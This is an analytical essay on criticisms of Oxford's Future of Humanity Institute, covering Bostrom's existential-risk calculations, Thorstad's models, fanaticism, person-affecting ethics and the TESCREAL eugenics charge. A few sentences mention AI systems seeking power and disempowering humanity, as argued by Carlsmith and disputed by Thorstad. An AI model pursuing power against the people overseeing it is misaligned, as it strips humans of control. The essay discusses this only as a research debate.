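# Criticisms of the Future of Humanity Institute: longtermism, TESCREAL and elitism

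## What the institute was and what it argued

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-run prospects and, increasingly, the threats to them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Although it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, most of its staff were not philosophers, and Bostrom spared them teaching and much of the usual pressure to publish in journals. Much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss catastrophic risks comes from the institute, as do several of the ideas its critics find dangerous.

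### The people and the movement around them

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute began with three salaried researchers besides the director, and that its first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence became its main focus from about 2010. Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, was one of the early hires. He and Bostrom already belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who believe people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans. Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

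Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, connected the institute to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, and the two set up Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give a tenth of their earnings to causes they judge effective. Effective altruism grew out of this and similar projects, and at first focused on poverty in the developing world. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Ough (2025) describes how many effective altruists, including Ord, then moved towards longtermism, the view that making the far future go better should be one of humanity's main moral concerns today.

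A more demanding version, called strong longtermism, holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions. A longtermist who doesn't accept the strong view can treat the far future as one priority among several. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued for strong longtermism in a paper that cites Bostrom's early work.

From 2021 FHI was based in Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded nonprofits. In its closing statement, FHI listed effective altruism and longtermism among the ideas it had helped originate. Critics who treat FHI, effective altruism and longtermism as one milieu therefore have evidence for the link.

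The same statement blamed the closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reprints Oxford's statement, which mentions only a routine review of research structures and thanks FHI for an "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that he had asked whether the closure was connected to his 1996 email about race and intelligence, which came to light in 2023, and that the university said it was not. None of these accounts gives FHI's philosophy as the reason, so the closure is poor evidence for or against that philosophy.

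### What counts as an existential risk

The central concept is broader than it sounds. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, his fullest statement of the case, from 2013, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for desirable development. He sorts the possible catastrophes into four classes:

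- human extinction before "technological maturity", meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets to that level;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and later wrecks them.

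Under Bostrom's definition, civilisation surviving for a very long time at roughly today's level of technology would count as an existential catastrophe. "Humanity" also includes descendants who have re-engineered themselves into another species, and Bostrom adds that permanently preventing this kind of transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". The definition therefore includes a view of what a good future would be, and someone with no transhumanist hopes could accept everything Bostrom writes about extinction and still object to the rest.

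Bostrom reports that people who had studied the matter typically put the total risk of such a catastrophe this century at 10 to 20 per cent. One informal poll, mainly of academic experts on global catastrophic risks, gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction alone. He concedes that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. He expects most of the danger to come from human activity, especially future biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and very little from asteroids or supervolcanoes, because humanity has survived such natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. His main argument depends much less on these figures than on how much a catastrophe would destroy.

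### The argument from astronomical stakes

The argument predates the institute. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the observation that stars are burning away energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people living good lives. To estimate the loss, he considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about 10³⁸ simulated human minds that the supercluster could run at a time. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second.

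A separate estimate covers only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person. With ten billion of them around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes from this that safety should take priority over speed, though he acknowledges that it looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing anyone does now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Whether settlement happens at all therefore matters far more than when. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, a figure based on one per cent of a billion years. Ough's summary of the paper, that any delay means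 waste on an astronomical scale, covers its opening but leaves out this conclusion.

Bostrom addresses that advice to "standard utilitarians", who he says should make reducing existential risk priorities one to four. He means total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome contains the most well-being in total, so adding happy lives counts as a gain. The same paper also considers a rival, "person-affecting" view, on which we owe our concern mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create extra people wrongs nobody. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or about 2.4 × 10¹¹ years in total. Bostrom places this vast loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Existential risk is then very important but does not outweigh all other concerns.

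Bostrom argues that even on a person-affecting view, the stakes could be enormous. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now living will survive long enough to enjoy the resources of a settled galaxy, their own expected gain could be very large. But a person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this also has a reason to hurry, because people now alive are dying of old age. Safety clearly ranks above speed only on the total view, which also counts the welfare of everyone who might live in the future.

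### Redoing the sums

Critics usually quote the argument as it appears in the 2013 paper. Bostrom opens with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second also prevents all future generations from living.

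To estimate the size of that gap, Bostrom takes what he says is the simplest case. He assumes that lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He then gives three estimates of the possible future, which differ in where and how people might live. In the table, an ordinary life is a hundred years.

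| Assumed future | Years of life | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Mostly emulated minds, running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

The biggest figure, then, counts years of life, and the matching number of lives is a hundred times smaller. It is possible to rebuild it from Bostrom's footnotes. For the biological estimate he supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet that can hold a billion people for a billion years, which implies about 10¹⁹ stars. Surround each with the computers of the 2003 paper, let them run for five billion years, and the total comes to roughly 10⁷⁸ operations, enough for something close to 10⁵⁴ years of emulated experience. (Bostrom prints 10⁷¹ operations. That looks like a failure to convert years into seconds, and nothing else depends on it.)

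The next step is to combine these totals with a small change in risk by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives.

Bostrom begins with the Earth-only future of 10¹⁶ lives and reduces existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", which is 10⁻⁸. The product is 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million, exactly as he states. Then he turns to the emulated minds and makes two concessions. He gives the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and he shrinks the reduction in risk to "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". Step by step:

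- 10⁵² lives at a credence of 1 per cent make 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
- 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom writes in the paper that the tiny reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger. Confusing lives with years of life cannot explain the difference, since counting in years would raise the result to 10³².

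The slip weakens Bostrom's case, so correcting it only makes the claim more extreme. Still, it is a little unsettling that a mistake of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion. Bostrom could fairly call this robustness. He had written in 2003 that what mattered was "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". A sceptic could answer that something is wrong with a calculation if its result can be this far off without affecting the conclusion.

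From this Bostrom draws the conclusion that has attracted most of the criticism. He writes that one "might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has greater expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion lives would also slightly raise or lower total existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit to the people saved.

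### How far Bostrom commits himself

Bostrom draws a practical rule from this argument, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting from impersonal concern for humankind, and grants that "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". He acknowledges in a footnote that problems about infinite values and extremely small chances remain unresolved. He also warns that speculative talk of risk could be used to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that the net effect could easily be more existential risk.

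Bostrom writes conditionally throughout, setting out what follows if one holds a utilitarian view of value. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) told an audience of effective altruists that one might question utilitarianism itself. A reader's guide to his work, *Nick Bostrom an introduction* (2021), calls the image of him as a "hardcore utilitarian" a common misconception and describes him as more of a pluralist, who sees utilitarianism as one useful framework among many.

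This defends Bostrom better than it defends his argument, which he does not rest on utilitarianism alone. In the 2013 abstract, he claims that "many theories of value" make even relatively small reductions in existential risk enormously valuable. He also lists among the paper's policy implications that one can make a moral case for ranking such reductions above every other global public good. Critics can dispute those claims whatever Bostrom privately believes.

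### Who objected, and when

FHI's ideas met little organised opposition until 2021, when the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, wrote a series of essays attacking longtermism as a dangerous ideology. That December, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released a paper on the narrow set of values behind research on existential risk. On 14 April 2024, two days before FHI closed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published the paper that set out "TESCREAL", their acronym for a bundle of seven ideologies, including longtermism, that they trace back to eugenics.

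Torres had once been a longtermist, and Cremer had been a research scholar at FHI. Cremer told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was "of low quality" and might even have harmed the understanding of global risk. She objected partly to its method of treating dangers such as AI, pandemics and climate change as separate categories. In her view, it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. According to Ough, FHI's usual reply is that studying these underlying causes is a valid approach but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution.

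People who share much of Bostrom's outlook have also disagreed with him. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that employs MacAskill and some former FHI staff, rejects maxipok on longtermist grounds. It argues that many actions could substantially change the long-term future without changing the risk of existential catastrophe, so following Bostrom's rule could lead to worse choices for the future, or even harmful ones.

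## Objections to the argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's calculations multiply the size of an enormous future by a small change in the chance of reaching it. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts their ethical assumptions, including total utilitarianism and the use of expected value, but argues that the results are far too high. He wrote his main papers on the subject at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre in the same building as FHI.

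### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and again in its successor, *High risk, low reward* (2023), borrows a simple model from Toby Ord of FHI and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing has value after extinction. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. Weight each century by the chance of completing it, add them all up, and the future is worth

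v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, close to the estimates Bostrom cites, that comes to four centuries.

Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk. People are then certain to get this century, worth one, and at the end of it they face the same prospects as people do today, worth another four, for a total of five. Without the intervention, they had an 80 per cent chance of the same five, which is worth four. So even complete success adds only one century of value, v, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f times v.

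In this model, the gain from making one century perfectly safe doesn't depend on the level of risk. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a century, the future would be worth 999 centuries, and making one century perfectly safe would raise that to 1,000, again a gain of one. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking a tenth of a point off a 20 per cent risk is worth a hundredth as much as taking it off a 0.2 per cent risk. People who want more spent on existential risk usually stress how high the risk is, but in this model a one-in-five risk every century leaves little future to save.

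Thorstad also considers the objection that later centuries will be bigger and better than ours. If value grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions, the same cut is worth 60.5. These gains are real but far smaller than Bostrom's figures. Under the original assumption of constant value, even an act that cut the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would be worth only 45 centuries.

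### What would have to make the future safe

The best reply drops the assumption that risk stays constant. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every century after it. If people survive this century, they can expect 999 more on average, for a total of 1,000. An 80 per cent chance of 1,000 centuries is worth 800. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries, compared with a gain of one when risk was assumed to be constant.

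How much of this still holds depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent, from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
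| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(In the text of his penultimate draft Thorstad puts the value at 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent. His own table and formula both give 16.)

Bostrom's argument needs the risk of extinction to be even lower than 0.1 per cent per century. At 0.1 per cent, humanity would last about 100,000 years on average, but the smallest of his three futures lasts a billion. For humanity to last that long on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

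Thorstad looks at several reasons for expecting a large drop in risk and finds none strong enough. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people started to care about everyone equally, its concern for safety would grow at most twentyfold, and the argument needs much more. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which Thorstad rates among the best arguments available, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk rises and then falls. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear for this century blame new technology, and it assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand this century, and a hostile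 AI could presumably follow people to Mars.

The biggest gap in Thorstad's case is that it doesn't address whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that it might, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote as too large a subject for the paper. In 2025 he, Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett published *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford volume in which Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems might seek power and disempower humanity. Thorstad disputes that argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but says it doesn't follow that AI systems would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. If he is right, AI is less of a threat than many longtermists believe, but much of the astronomical value still depends on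 whether AI could make the world permanently safe, which is a separate question.

A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), applies similar reasoning to published estimates. It starts with Bostrom's claim that cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. That works if the cut applies to the total risk over a billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. A seemingly tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require a very large cut in the risk per century. Bostrom could answer that a tiny cut in this century's risk is enough if all later centuries are safe, but that answer again depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

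Thorstad's other two complaints are that estimates ignore dangers besides the one under study, and that they assume a large population when standard demographic models project a shrinking one. Accounting for other dangers can greatly raise the estimated cost of saving a year of life. In one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put that cost at $18 to $50 for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. If total existential risk is 20 per cent a century, most of the people the programme saves from a pandemic soon face extinction from something else, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for good global health charities.

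The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that nobody should be certain of a model in which danger never ends. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one catastrophe and before another struck. Preventing the first catastrophe would then be about a hundred times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but that reduction hardly matters next to 10⁵² lives.

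This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Thorstad has disproved the argument, because his models depend on near-certainty that risk will stay high. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a huge future. A commenter under the post noticed that the revised case adds a second claim, that some technology, if people handle it well, could remove nearly all the remaining danger. Funders who doubt this claim have less reason to be persuaded. The revised case also relies heavily on the idea that a large enough number can make up for a very small probability.

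### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

In decision theory, fanaticism means letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain, modest good. Bostrom's comparison between a minuscule cut in risk and a billion lives saved for certain is a clear example. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it would be hasty to dismiss this reasoning as ablunder.

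Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only a tenth of a per cent, so refusing seems absurdly timid. But after 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

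Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these features:

- It is reckless: for any certain good, however great, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better.
- It is timid: it sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

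Their "recklessness" is nearly the same as fanaticism. Maximizing expected value leads to it whenever value has no upper limit, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize is better than a certain good if the prize is more than a trillion times as good. Total utilitarians set no such limit, so they can't easily avoid recklessness. Putting a ceiling on value would avoid it, but that is timid, and timidity also has odd results. For instance, the best action today can depend on events long ago in a remote galaxy that no one could have influenced.

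So the charge of fanaticism doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, since anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something else that looks wrong. But his conclusion doesn't follow from simple arithmetic either. Someone who would refuse the devil's last ticket can also reject Bostrom's conclusion without ending up in a worse theoretical position.

Many longtermists would rather not depend on tiny probabilities. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, describes Bostrom's early framing as very counterintuitive and says the argument doesn't depend on it. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. Caring about a reduction of that size doesn't require an exotic decision theory. But by Thorstad's result, if the risk stays at one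 in six per century, the whole future is worth only five centuries. Belfield's numbers therefore avoid fanaticism and still produce an astronomical payoff only if the danger soon passes.

### People who may never exist

All these sums count people who don't exist yet and may never do so. Torres thinks this is the basic error. *A Harmful Idea*, Torres's rejoinder to one of FHI's defenders, discusses "Jack", who could have come into existence two decades ago and now never will. Nobody mourns Jack, and he isn't suffering. Yet if a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists, as Bostrom assumes, then your best friend's death is no worse than Jack's absence, apart from the grief it causes. Torres finds that incredible. Other philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, have defended the more general idea that adding happy people doesn't in itself make the world better.

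In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, FHI's Avital Balwit (2021) asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many would grieve because they wanted children, but Balwit thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be there to enjoy the good things in life. Torres flatly denies that this absence of people would be bad.

Neither intuition settles the matter. Torres acknowledges that person-affecting views have problems. The best known is Parfit's non-identity problem. Big policy choices change who comes into existence, so a policy that leaves the people of 2200 miserable may harm none of them, because they would never have lived without it. Balwit defends the total view by arguing that every theory of population has strange implications. This is a reason not to dismiss the total view, but it only weakly supports letting that view override everything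 else.

Bostrom allowed in 2003 that existential risk can matter a great deal even if possible future people are not counted. Eight billion people are alive now, and a one-percentage-point cut in the chance that something kills them all soon would save 80 million of them in expectation. Balwit mentions this line of argument, and Thorstad allows that some projects may be cheap enough to justify on these grounds alone. But if only living people count, Bostrom's smallest cut in risk, one part in 10²⁰, is worth less than a ten-billionth of a life, and efforts to prevent extinction would have to compete with malaria nets on cost per life saved.

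Counting only living people does not always favour caution either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only their interests and asks when people should build AI far more capable than themselves. Since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, Bostrom compares the project to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The AI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Import AI (2026) quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

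Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his considered advice. His preface to the online version says that the paper leaves out the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Still, the paper is awkward for critics who assume that Bostrom's philosophy becomes safer if it leaves out possible future people.

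### Giant massacres and small missteps

In two 2021 essays, in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, Torres focused more on how the argument might affect people who believe it than on whether it is sound. Torres claimed that longtermism makes any disaster short of an existential catastrophe look trivial and could excuse almost anything done to prevent such a catastrophe. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Torres quotes, agreed that this way of thinking can shrink present problems "to almost nothing".

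Much of the dispute concerns quotations. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom calls a catastrophe from which civilisation could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit points out that Torres left out the next sentence, where Bostrom compares existential catastrophe with the collapse of global civilisation and writes that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replies that "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking, whereas the concepts of existential risk and maxipok do a lot.

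Balwit is right about the passage, since a reader who saw only the line about the misstep would wrongly think that Bostrom was indifferent to mass death. But Torres has a point about the ranking, because someone can call two outcomes unimaginably bad and still spend all their money on preventing one of them. Bostrom's remark that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" would suit Torres's purpose better. Its meaning doesn't change in context, though the quoted passage doesn't mention poverty or animal suffering. Those examples come from Singer, from whom Torres takes the quotation.

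Torres also quoted Bostrom's advice about priorities one to four without its opening words, "for standard utilitarians", so the shortened quotation is not evidence of Bostrom's own priorities. Torres answers that the target is the view, not Bostrom, but the omitted words identify that view and should have been kept.

Balwit and Torres disagree less about climate change than they appear to. Balwit says longtermists plainly care about it but disagree about whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse. Someone can doubt that it will and still think it terrible. She adds that longtermists are deciding where extra money would do most good, and that climate change already gets $5 billion to $9 billion a year from philanthropists, against roughly $200 million for longtermist causes. Torres denies ever claiming that longtermists don't care, and tentatively agrees that climate change is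 unlikely to stop humanity from eventually colonising space. Balwit's distinction does not address Torres's objection, which is that the category of existential catastrophe can include 800 million years of contented life at today's level of technology but exclude a climate disaster that kills millions.

Another FHI employee who answered the *Aeon* essay conceded more, granting that some early and prominent longtermists had arguably overdone the techno-utopian side and that their grand rhetoric could put people off. But the employee argued that Torres had mistaken this strand for longtermism as a whole. Belfield, answering an earlier short book by Torres, likewise accepted that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that Ord's version of longtermism escapes them. For example, Ord wants a "long reflection" in which humanity decides what future it wants before it re-engineers itself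 or settles space on a large scale. These replies defend longtermism better than they defend Bostrom. Torres says the target was always the version found in Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and accepts the label "longtermist" in a looser sense.

### Whether the argument could excuse atrocity

Torres cites a scenario from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. In it, the head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives is 10¹⁶, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany.

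The FHI employee who conceded the point about rhetoric thought the president would be misusing the argument, because a nuclear attack could easily start a wider war and so raise existential risk, and because an intelligence chief's hunch is not the kind of probability that Bostrom's reasoning assumes. That is probably true, but it rules out attacking Germany only because the attack might backfire. Torres makes the general point about a different case, arguing that a theory that implies we should kill babies is badly wrong, even if circumstances always provide some reason not to.

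Belfield answers that every form of consequentialism faces this objection, and that longtermists needn't be consequentialists. He adds that the charge is odd given how much weight longtermists put on peace and disarmament. The objection is old, but an ordinary consequentialist would consider such an attack only if millions of lives were visibly at risk, while on Bostrom's numbers a one-in-a-million suspicion would be enough.

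Balwit relies more on how longtermists behave. They write papers warning about fanaticism, their organisations publish advice against doing harm for good ends, and Häggström resents the way Torres used his example. *A Harmful Idea* does not cover this part of her essay. She also says that longtermists take moral uncertainty seriously, giving weight to several ethical theories at once, and that this restrains them from extreme acts. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value across theories, a common proposal, then anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must act recklessly, because its enormous stakes outweigh those of every other theory. Moral uncertainty would then restrain longtermists only if they weighed theories in some other way or accepted firm limits on what they may do to people. Balwit calls it an open question whether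 longtermism is more prone than other ideologies to justifying atrocities.

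## The TESCREAL charge: shared ideology and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that longtermism descends from eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Eugenics was used to justify atrocities, which is one reason they consider longtermism more dangerous than other ideologies. They began using their acronym, TESCREAL, in 2023, a year before the online journal *First Monday* published their paper on it.

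Gebru and Torres begin their paper by arguing that nobody can design adequate safety tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because it has no particular job for engineers to test. They then ask why so many researchers treat building it as an obvious goal. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, gives their answer, that the thinking behind the goal is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes their evidence as the writings of leading figures in AGI, journalists' reports on who funds whom, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism.

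### Seven movements and one philosopher

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that their draft had to list all the movements Bostrom was connected with, and then do the same for other people. The grouping of movements is therefore modelled on Bostrom's own connections.

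| Term | Meaning | Link to Bostrom or FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans | Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | A libertarian transhumanism of the late 1980s and 1990s that hoped for limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan | Bostrom and Sandberg were both Extropians |
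| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake human intelligence, and people should help to bring this about | Torres says Bostrom anticipates this event |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Torres calls Bostrom a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote its modern manifesto |
| Rationalism | A community around the web forum LessWrong that tries to reason better | Torres says Bostrom has very close ties to it |
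| Effective altruism | A movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources | Ord helped start it, and FHI shared offices with one of its main organisations |
| Longtermism | Making the far future go better should be one of humanity's main moral concerns today | Bostrom's early papers helped found it |

These links vary a lot in strength. Founding an association is good evidence that someone holds its views. The link to cosmism is weak because it rests on a colleague's views, which are hardly evidence of anyone else's. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. For most of the other movements, FHI's history supports Gebru and Torres fairly well.

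But they claim much more than overlapping membership. Their paper combines five claims:

- The seven movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism.
- Many of the same people and funders appear across them.
- They share a vision of a posthuman future in space, with apocalypse as the alternative.
- The prejudices of the old eugenicists, including racism and contempt for disabled people, persist among their members.
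- These ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

Bostrom's memberships support the claim about shared people. The others need evidence of their own.

### From selective breeding to gene editing

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children ("positive" eugenics) and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none ("negative" eugenics), so any change would take many generations. These ideas encouraged immigration restrictions, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilisation. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979.

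The second wave grew out of genetic engineering and other new technologies from the 1970s onwards. These technologies might change human traits within a single generation, and individuals or parents, rather than the state, would choose the changes. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", though Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

Transhumanism connects the two waves, largely through the biologist Julian Huxley. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, notes that Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley hoped that humanity would "transcend itself". Torres compares this with a passage in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which warns that preserving humanity forever as it is now might mean "relinquishing the greater part of our potential".

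As the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes, Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes instead trace transhumanism to humanism and the Enlightenment. Bostrom has also written that racism is unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which he mostly wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and their assumptions about race and class. A movement can have more than one ancestor, so Bostrom's history is compatible with Huxley's role.

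The charge depends largely on what "eugenics" means. If it covers any deliberate attempt to influence inherited traits, then transhumanism is eugenics, but so is screening embryos for a fatal childhood disease. If it means coercion based on a ranking of races and classes, Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society proves very little about FHI, and Gebru and Torres need direct evidence that the ranking persists.

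Tracing the history of a view can show what influenced it and where old assumptions may survive, but it can't show that the view is false. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and his support for eugenics doesn't discredit conservation. Similarly, the strength of Thorstad's objections to Bostrom's calculations doesn't depend on whether Bostrom's ideas can be traced back to Galton.

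Critics can also trace the ancestry of any view, including Gebru and Torres's. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of millenarianism to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid twentieth century. Even if the post is right about that ancestry, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AI companies.

### The 1996 email

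The most damaging direct evidence about FHI's founder, Bostrom, is a message he sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, nine years before he founded the institute. Then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, he wrote in crude terms that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He argued that such bluntness might be a poor strategy with outsiders, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most of them would interpret such a statement.

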